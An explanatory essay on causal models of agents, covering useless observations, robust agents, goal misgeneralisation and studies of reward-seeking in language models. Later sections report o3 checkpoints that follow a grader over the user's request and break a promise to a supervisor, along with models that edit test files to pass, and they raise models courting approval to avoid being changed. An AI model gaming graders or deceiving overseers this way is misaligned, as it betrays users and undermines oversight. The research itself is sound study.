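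Suppose the tea-maker leaves the kitchen and decides to stay away for D minutes. The utility U is highest when D equals the wait Y. As before, guests G affect both the water L and the cups C, and only the water affects the wait. The tea-maker sees the water and the cups.

An observation is useless if it carries no further information about the utility once the decision and the agent's other observations are known. A procedure called d-separation checks this on the diagram. It traces every path between the observation and the utility, whichever way the arrows point. A path is blocked in either of these cases:

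- It passes through a known variable K in the pattern → K → or ← K →.
- It passes through a variable where two arrows meet, → K ←, and neither K nor any of its effects is known.

If every path is blocked, the agent can ignore the observation. The cups connect to the utility through C ← G → L → Y → U, which is blocked because the water level is known, and through D, which is blocked because the decision is known. The tea-maker can therefore ignore the cups. If the kettle is opaque and has no gauge, the first path is open and the cups are worth counting, although they still have no effect on the wait.

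Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can correctly rule out more observations than d-separation does. If d-separation doesn't rule an observation out, some set of mechanisms and utilities with the same diagram makes it valuable, though it may still be worthless with the actual mechanisms.

Ignoring useless observations also makes a good policy easier to find. An agent with five yes-or-no observations and two possible actions has about 4.3 billion deterministic policies to choose from. Ignoring one observation reduces that number to 65,536. Milch and Koller, in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, use this kind of reduction to speed up the analysis of games.

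### Unseen causes and useless levers

A policy can respond to something the agent never observes. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their grades. Gender affects neither the school nor the grades, so the prediction need not depend on it. Race is not an input to the predictor, and adding it would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. A change in race could still change the school and therefore the prediction.

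Everitt and colleagues say a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. To find out whether a diagram allows one, they delete the arrows from useless observations to the decision and check whether a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision. The path from race through school remains. If the university hides the school from the predictor, that path disappears and the predictor can't respond to race, although race would now be worth knowing.

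The rule for what an agent should try to influence is stricter. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a lever that operates a door. The door determines both the reward and the state of a light. A learner that doesn't separate causes from correlations is likely to treat the light as a cause of the reward and learn a policy as if it controlled the light. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. In this example, such a path runs through the door but not the light.

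The light could still be useful to an agent that can't see the door. So the proposal's first premise, that behavior should depend on a feature only if that feature causally affects the target, applies to what an agent should try to change but not to what it should observe.

### When the rules change

Finding out which rules an agent has to know, such as how fast the kettle heats, takes a different test. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) developed one for games. In its example, Alice wants to poison a tree that blocks her view, and her neighbor Bob may call a tree doctor if the tree looks sick. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor, because it affects the chance that the tree dies. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he can see whether the tree is sick.

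The test adds an imaginary parent to the other player's decision, representing the rule behind it. If d-separation blocks every path from this parent to the agent's utility, given the agent's own decision and observations, the agent can ignore the rule. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, apply the test to every variable, not only to decisions. For the kettle it gives these results:

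| Rule that might change | Tea-maker sees water and cups | Tea-maker sees only cups |
|---|---|---|
| How many guests come | can ignore | may matter |
| How much water each guest adds | can ignore | may matter |
| How many cups each guest adds | can ignore | may matter |
| How many minutes each litre takes | may matter | may matter |

Someone making tea who sees the water needs to know only about changes to the kettle, while someone who relies on the cups also needs to know about the office cleaner.

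An agent that uses a proxy has to keep track of every rule that connects the proxy to the outcome. This is a practical reason to rely on direct causes where possible, even for someone who doesn't expect extreme changes. Koller and Milch describe a card game with the same problem. One player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. To judge what the bet reveals about the card, the second player has to know how the first player bets.

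### Decisions with later consequences

Indirect causes matter more when an agent acts repeatedly. In the kettle example, a tea-maker who can see the water doesn't need to count the guests, but one who has to plan several rounds of tea does, because the number of guests affects how much water the next round will need.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies invariant causal prediction to reinforcement learning. In its basic setting, all environments share underlying states, dynamics and rewards, but the agent's observations differ, as they would if someone moved a robot's camera. The agent needs a description of its situation that leaves out everything irrelevant to present and future reward. A robot that washes dishes should treat two kitchens as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs.

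Zhang and colleagues prove that the causal ancestors of the reward are enough for such a description. These are the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. The proof assumes that variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable.

Their example is CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires the velocities of both. An agent that kept only the direct causes of the reward couldn't tell a pole that was falling from one that was swinging back upright.

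Their linear method finds the ancestors by running invariant causal prediction repeatedly. It looks first for causes of the reward, then for causes of each variable it has found, and stops when it finds nothing new. Like invariant causal prediction itself, this method is too slow for images, so for those they train a network to predict rewards and future observations from features that reveal as little as possible about which environment an image came from.

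They tested this second method on images of a simulated running cheetah against backgrounds of different colors. When trained with two backgrounds, it predicted the cheetah's movements against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. It did worse with only one training background, because nothing in the data distinguished the cheetah from the background.

As with prediction, an irrelevant variable that stays constant throughout training can remain in the description. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also requires that the environments not intervene on the reward's ancestors. If the cart's motor became weaker in one environment, the method could still find the right variables, but the same description would no longer predict the same future in every environment. The theorem therefore helps identify which variables an agent should attend to, but it covers only differences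 between environments that the agent should ignore.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse can't see where the cheese is, and its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

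A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. Either it goes right and the cheese is there, or it slips left and the cheese is there:

P(cheese, if it chooses right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With the original numbers this is 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. The table shows what happens when p or q changes.

| p | q | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
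| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | right |

Going right succeeds with probability 1/2 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2, so it is the better choice exactly when (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a mechanism has changed and the mouse will succeed less often, but it should still go right. If q falls to 0.1, the mouse should go left, unless p has also fallen to 0.25, in which case it should still go right.

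Under the proposal's definition, both p and q are substantive, because changing either one alters the mechanism that determines whether the mouse gets the cheese. That is right for someone predicting how often the mouse will succeed. But whether the mouse should act differently also depends on the size of the change and on the other mechanism.

Which changes the mouse should respond to also depends on what it can observe. If it could smell which square held the cheese, it would choose that square and succeed 75% of the time whatever the value of q, so it could ignore changes in q. The smell would raise its success rate by 5 percentage points when q is 0.9 and by 20 when q is 0.6.

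### Testing for adaptation

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving every variable in a causal model a mechanism variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its parents. In the mouse example, one mechanism variable stands for p, one for q and one for the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes.

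A second set of experiments distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in p, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the model includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure labels the position as the mouse's goal.

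Adaptation causes problems for the methods that learn from invariance, because they assume that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a researcher uses two environments, one with q = 0.9 and one with q = 0.1, to predict which way the mouse will go. The mouse's decision rule differs between them, even though nobody has intervened on the mouse, because it has learned where the cheese usually is in each. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the assumption of independent mechanisms fails for an agent's decision rule whenever the agent adapts to the other mechanisms. Data about people and companies will often have this problem.

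An influence diagram can also mislead when one mechanism depends on another. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that developers often fit such a model to past clicks. A change in how people react to recommended posts would then change the predicted clicks, which would change the recommender's policy. The diagram looks the same whether or not the model was fitted this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the analysis is reliable only if no mechanism responds to another, apart from the agents' decision rules.

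### Changes the agent doesn't know about

A mouse can't adapt to a change it has no way of learning about. If someone moves the cheese to the left for a single trial, a mouse that has learned to go right will still go right. But if the cheese is usually on the left over many trials, the mouse can learn to go left. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made afterwards. The agent can take only the earlier ones into account.

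They apply the same distinction to machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once it is frozen after training, but the training process is.

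Whether a response counts as adaptation or ordinary observation depends on the model, just as the kettle's power could be either an input or part of a mechanism. Suppose a sign shows the current value of q, and the mouse's fixed rule is to go right if the number is above one half. The mouse then responds correctly to every change in q without changing its rule. A frozen policy can do the same if its observations reveal what has changed and its training has prepared it to use them.

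An agent often isn't told about a change and has to infer it from results. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats shifts as interventions on a causal model, and its agent tracks probabilities both for the current state and for which shift has occurred. Suppose the mouse knows that q is either 0.9 or 0.1 and learns only whether it got the cheese. If it assigns probability w to q = 0.9, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.4w and choosing left with probability 0.7 − 0.4w, so it should choose right when w is above one half.

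A mouse that starts out 95% confident that q is 0.9 should not switch after one failure, because choosing right fails 30% of the time even when nothing has changed. One failure lowers its confidence to 89%. Left becomes the better choice only after four failures in a row.

The best achievable chance of success is the higher of two straight lines in w. The same paper proves more generally that, over any fixed number of steps, the value of the best plan is the maximum of a set of linear functions of the agent's probabilities, even when the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred. Standard planning methods for uncertain states rely on this property, so researchers can extend them to uncertain shifts.

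### Robust agents and causal models

The mouse needs to know about both the ice and the cheese to respond correctly to changes in either. More generally, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the agent's own policy.

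Richens and Everitt call these changes local interventions. Each alters a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it, shifting it or reversing it. The set also includes random mixtures of such changes, and these mixtures are central to the proof.

Suppose someone bets on which square holds the cheese, and a researcher who doesn't know q wants to infer it from the bets:

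1. The researcher announces that with probability r the cheese will stay where it is, and that otherwise it will go in the left square. The chance that it is on the right is now r × q.
2. The best bet is "right" if r × q is above one half and "left" if it is below.
3. The researcher varies r and finds that the bettor switches at r = 5/9. At that point r × q must be one half, so q is 0.9.
4. If it might matter which cook put out the cheese, the researcher can announce that a particular cook is on duty and repeat the procedure. Comparing the results for different cooks shows whether the cook affects where the cheese goes.

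An imperfect bettor may switch a little early or late. If a correct bet is worth 1 and the regret is at most 0.05, the researcher can conclude only that q is between about 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt show that for small regrets the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret, and that the model may miss weak causal links.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This is true of the bettor and of the tea-maker, but not of the mouse, whose choice affects where it ends up.
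- At least some changes in the environment would change the best policy.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The changes can affect any variable in the environment, including ones the agent can't observe, and no common causes are missing from the model.
- The mechanisms and utilities are not among a set of rare exceptions. For example, a variable that affects only how widely an outcome varies, and not its average, may have no effect on the best decision and so leave no trace in the policy.

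The third assumption is less restrictive than it looks. An agent that does well without being told about a change could do equally well if it were told and ignored the announcement, so uninformed agents also need any knowledge that the theorem requires of informed ones.

The fourth assumption is much more demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't experiment on them. To make good decisions whatever the treatment does, the doctor has to know how the diseases, symptoms and side effects are causally related. A doctor who will see only a few kinds of treatment may need to know much less. Nastl and Hardt's models did well in new environments by using every available feature, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models were tested on only a few mild changes.

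The model that the theorem recovers includes more than the causes of the outcome. If the doctor uses a symptom to choose a diagnosis, the symptom affects the utility through that choice, so the model has to include how the disease produces the symptom. As in the kettle example, an agent can use effects of the target as proxies and remain robust, provided it knows what produces them and responds when that changes.

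Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy after any such change, and an approximate model is enough to find one with low regret. The model doesn't depend on the goal, so an agent could use it for a different goal defined on the same variables.

The theorem shows that someone who could observe the agent's choices under enough different changes could work out the model. It doesn't show that the agent stores the model explicitly or reasons with it. It also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit two causal structures that call for different policies after some change, no learning method can guarantee low regret under both. In that case, learning to be robust is at least as hard as finding the right causal structure.

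### From changing environments to changing tasks

A later theorem replaces the many changes to the environment with many different tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out instructions with up to n successive steps in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Its success rate on each task is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable rate. They prove that the agent's policy determines the probability P of each possible result of each action, with an error of at most

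√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result that occurs 75% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.20 when n is 11, but no larger than 0.06 when n is 101. In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. Each choice shows which goal is easier to achieve, and together the choices narrow down the probability.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy reveals nothing useful about these probabilities. To choose the best action, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

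This theorem covers decisions that affect the environment, as the mouse's do, but it assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the environment's rules stay fixed. The model it recovers predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but may not predict what would happen if something else intervened on a single variable. The theorem therefore supports the claim that capable agents need to know how their environment works, but it isn't direct evidence about how they respond when a mechanism changes.

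*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses the same question for robust decisions under uncertainty. The causal theorem now also has a version for decisions that affect the environment, cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, so results of this kind are no longer limited to agents, such as bettors, that can't influence the outcome.

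## Does the verdict depend on which goal the system has?

An agent can know how its surroundings work and still pursue an outcome that nobody wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

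The training levels fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right end, because any run that achieved one also achieved the other. Once someone changes the level, a run can achieve one goal without the other.

| Change to the level | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants the right end |
|---|---|---|
| The coin moves to the left end | should turn around | should keep running right |
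| The level continues past the coin | should stop at the coin | should keep running right |
| The background changes color | should ignore it | should ignore it |

The coin's position is therefore substantive for the first agent but spurious for the second, because in training the coin only happened to be at the place the second agent was trying to reach.

More varied levels would show whether the reward depends on the coin or the right end. If the coin could be anywhere, reaching it would still predict the reward, but reaching the right end would not. An agent trained on such levels may still take a while to learn the difference. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent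 moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in a third phase. The data distinguished the cheese from the corner throughout training, but for part of that time the agent's behavior better fit the goal of reaching the corner.

### An even answer to an odd request

Language models face a similar ambiguity when software, called the grader, scores their answers and the score serves as the reward. Højmark and colleagues report a test of a late checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

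The note about the grader is irrelevant to a model whose goal is to do what the user asked, but it is the most important thing in the prompt for a model whose goal is a high score. For the model that seeks a high score, the word "odd" is also misleading.

Researchers call the second kind of behavior reward-seeking, meaning that the system conditions its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that simply solves problems well also scores highly, so a high score alone doesn't show reward-seeking.

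A single transcript can't show much either. Højmark and colleagues note in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), that they hand-picked this one, and the model might have read the metadata as a correction to the request. Notes in a prompt can also mislead researchers in the opposite direction. In another transcript, the model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. Anyone who looked only at its answer would have concluded that it cared about users.

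Reading the model's reasoning helps detect reward-seeking, but it misses cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore change what a model believes about its grader without putting anything in the prompt. They then check whether its behavior changes too. The procedure has four steps:

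1. Write documents describing a world where the grader prefers one way of doing something and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks.
4. Compare how often each copy does the thing in question.

The roughly 4,600 documents for each party's preference imitate formats such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They describe only what the parties want, never how AI models behave, so a model can't produce the effect by imitating AI behavior described in them.

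Most of the experiments use choices of programming style that have no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. Let f be the use of comprehensions, G the grader and D the opposing party. The measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of valid answers that use f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100. A model that uses comprehensions 90% of the time out of habit, whatever anyone prefers, has a gap of zero.

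For most results, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. Subtracting the raw rates would understate changes in habits that are already very rare or very common. For example, going from 1% to 5% and going from 50% to 54% are both increases of four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2.

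Højmark and colleagues added the opposing party because of a problem in early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions. Documents about one party had changed the model's behavior by changing its beliefs about another, which Woodward's conditions on interventions rule out. Giving the parties opposing preferences prevents this, because a model that has read that the leadership wants loops can't use comprehensions to please the leadership.

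They also matched the two parties' documents in number, length, structure and tone. As a control, they included a fictional European regulation, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code, and measured the gaps between pairs of parties that didn't include the grader.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

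On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was set against users, leadership or European law. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much less. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

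The flat gaps between other parties are reassuring, but they don't rule out the possibility that the model preferred the grader all along and later checkpoints merely absorbed the documents better. In that case, the grader's gap would also have grown while gaps between parties the model ranked equally stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. They concluded that neither accounted for the increase.

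A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. In the broken-promises task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish the job without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

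| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. In the 9% condition, the leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was honest because the grader rewarded honesty, or at least it was far less honest when the grader didn't. This makes the 9% easy to misread as good behavior. In a separate test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

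The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, so that figure doesn't mean the documents taught it to lie. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty and so bring it to mind. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

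### Does the measurement work?

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap reveals what a model is trying to do by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party (users, the grader or the leadership). On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap against users was 81 points for comprehensions.

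The results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On the other three sets of tasks, it leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and users conflicted, though its gaps had moved towards users compared with the original model. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, since the original model already favored the grader and training had instilled the new disposition only weakly. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but a failed test explained afterwards is weaker support than a successful one.

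The better evidence comes from two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap for comprehensions on short problems rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest a general tendency to satisfy graders and not just one learned trick.

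The o3 result comes from only one training run, and most of the tasks are short. Training on the documents creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. Something left out of the comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, might influence the model more than anything included. Differences between the documents could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but they can't easily explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

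A failure to find reward-seeking is also hard to interpret, because the documents needed a lot of adjustment before models acted on them. In the only replication attempt so far, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Perhaps Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking, or perhaps the method needs more adjustment for a new model. So far, the growth of reward-seeking has been found only in o3's training and may not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

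### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training can spread a habit that never causes any reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off a model's answers, the change in its average level after a training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. The trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to become more likely.

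Suppose a prompt includes a hint, and 40% of a model's answers match it. Half of these are right, compared with a quarter of the other answers. If a training step makes every right answer 20% more likely and compensates by making every wrong answer less likely, the share that matches the hint rises from 40% to about 42%, even though the hint is not part of the reward.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints of this kind and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Here more variety would help the intended goal, because training on several levels of hint accuracy would show that the hint's relation to the right answer changes while the arithmetic's relation to it stays the same.

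The argument about reward-seeking says that variety can also help an unintended goal. *Physics of RL* sets it out in a toy model that divides a system's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The average reward in an environment is then

p × r + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, r is what they earn on average, and l is what the other attempts earn. The last quantity reflects local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment and may be useless in the next.

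A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 is reward-seeking, that such attempts earn 0.6 and others 0.5, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Reward-seeking attempts then become more common than others after 51 rounds. But if local skill catches up after 30 rounds, the advantage disappears while only about 2% of attempts are reward-seeking. Suppose instead that the 51 rounds are spread over ten environments, and that reward-seeking carries over fully between them but local skill doesn't carry over at all. Reward-seeking then still benefits from all 51 rounds, while local skill has only five or six rounds to improve in each environment.

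In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. This assumes that thinking about reward helps from the start and transfers better than local skill, and neither is guaranteed. A system can also learn what earns reward in each environment without representing reward. The o3 experiment is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it, because Højmark and colleagues studied one run and didn't vary how diverse the training was.

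Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, replaces the toy model with a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favor equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

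### When reward is the target

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested in their dialogue that a system learn whatever leads to reward in all its training episodes. Such a system could still learn the wrong thing, because meeting the grader's criteria leads to reward more reliably than doing the intended task does.

Suppose a model writes programs and gets a reward whenever a program passes the tests. Users are satisfied whenever the program solves their problem. One environment has thorough tests and the other has weak tests. In both, half of the programs solve the problem, and 90% of those pass. Of the programs that don't solve it, 10% pass the thorough tests and 60% pass the weak ones.

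| What we know about the program | Chance of reward: thorough tests, weak tests | Chance that the user is satisfied: thorough tests, weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the tests | 100%, 100% | 90%, 60% |
| It fails the tests | 0%, 0% | 10%, 20% |
| It solves the problem | 90%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| It doesn't solve the problem | 10%, 60% | 0%, 0% |

If the target is reward, passing the tests is invariant and solving the problem is not, while if the target is the user's satisfaction, the reverse is true. The programs and environments are the same in both cases, and neither verdict involves a statistical mistake. When the target is reward, solving the problem is an indirect cause whose effect depends on something in between, like the number of guests in the kettle example.

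So a method that looks for invariant causes of reward may pick out the grader's preferences instead of the task the grader is supposed to measure. This is an inference from how such methods work. Højmark and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that adding an invariance penalty would make o3 more of a reward-seeker.

If the inference is right, adding environments doesn't fix the problem as it did for the coin agent. If the tests were perfect in every environment, passing and solving would always coincide, and the data would fit both goals. If some of the tests were flawed, the data would favor passing as the goal. Højmark and colleagues make a related point about ordinary training, where the usual remedy for a system that has learned the wrong goal is to add cases where the two goals conflict. That works for the coin, because an agent that runs right loses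 reward when the coin is on the left. It may not work for reward-seeking, because a system that correctly predicts what the grader wants loses no reward, whatever cases are added.

### Which features become goals

When the training data fit several goals, something other than the data must determine which one a system learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what that might be in small mazes where they controlled everything else. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. An agent that always reaches the red cross might be pursuing crosses, red things or only red crosses, and it gets the same training reward in each case.

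Brown and Young tested 108 agents in this part of the study. Some had learned one goal, and others had learned a second goal afterwards. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

The agents didn't behave at random in these unfamiliar mazes. When Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, the scores predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. The preferences followed three patterns:

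- Shape usually mattered more than color. The cross was the most influential feature, and black was the least.
- Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even if the second goal didn't include them.
- A feature that both goals shared became more valuable and left less room for new ones. An agent that learns to seek red crosses and then black crosses, for example, would come to value black less than if the two goals had different shapes.

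Because of the third pattern, reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

These results don't follow from what causes the reward. In a maze with only a red cross, color and shape predict the reward equally well, so an invariance test would not favor either. The preference for shape comes from the network, and Brown and Young note that earlier work on image networks found the same bias. The effect of order comes from the agent's history. If an agent learns to seek a red cross and then a black ring, the rule that determines its reward has changed completely, but part of the old goal survives.

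The patterns are regular enough to predict. Brown and Young describe an agent's preferences with a few hidden variables and simulate how each stage of training should change them. Their predictions fit well, even for kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to build the method. Someone who knows how an agent was trained can therefore make a good guess about its goals before testing it, at least for agents that look for colored shapes in small mazes.

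### What a system tracks and what it should track

Whether a system's behavior tracks a feature is a question about the system that experiments can answer. Someone can move the coin, delete the note about the grader or swap the model's beliefs, and see what the system does. Kenton and colleagues use a similar method to find a system's goals, and they define agents by how they adapt to changes in the effects of their actions.

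Such experiments need careful design because two systems can respond to the same feature for different reasons. A model whose goal is to help users may use the grader's preference as evidence of what users want. It would stop following the grader once it learned that users wanted something else, which is the case Højmark and colleagues' pairs of documents create. The experiment still can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid being changed, because both follow the grader while the grader is watching. To separate them, a researcher would have to make approval useless for avoiding changes and see whether the model still pursued it, as Kenton and colleagues did when they cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese.

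Finding out which features a system tracks doesn't tell us which ones it should track. Suppose experiments prove that the coin agent is trying to reach the right end of the level. That counts as a failure only because its designers wanted it to collect the coin. If they had wanted it to run to the right end and put the coin there as an incentive, running right would be correct, and an agent that turned back for a misplaced coin would have the wrong goal. The training levels and rewards could be identical in both cases.

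The goal has to come from somewhere else, such as a user's request, a developer's intention or a law. These can conflict, as they do by design in Højmark and colleagues' documents. An invariance test can measure which one a model follows but can't determine which should take priority, so a 78-point gap in the grader's favor is no reason to think the model should follow the grader.

Once someone has supplied the goal, though, they can't also choose which features matter for it. If a user wants an odd number, the note about the grader is irrelevant, no matter how many training environments rewarded models for reading such notes. The note would be relevant if a researcher sent the same prompt to test whether models notice stray metadata, and hoped for a 4.
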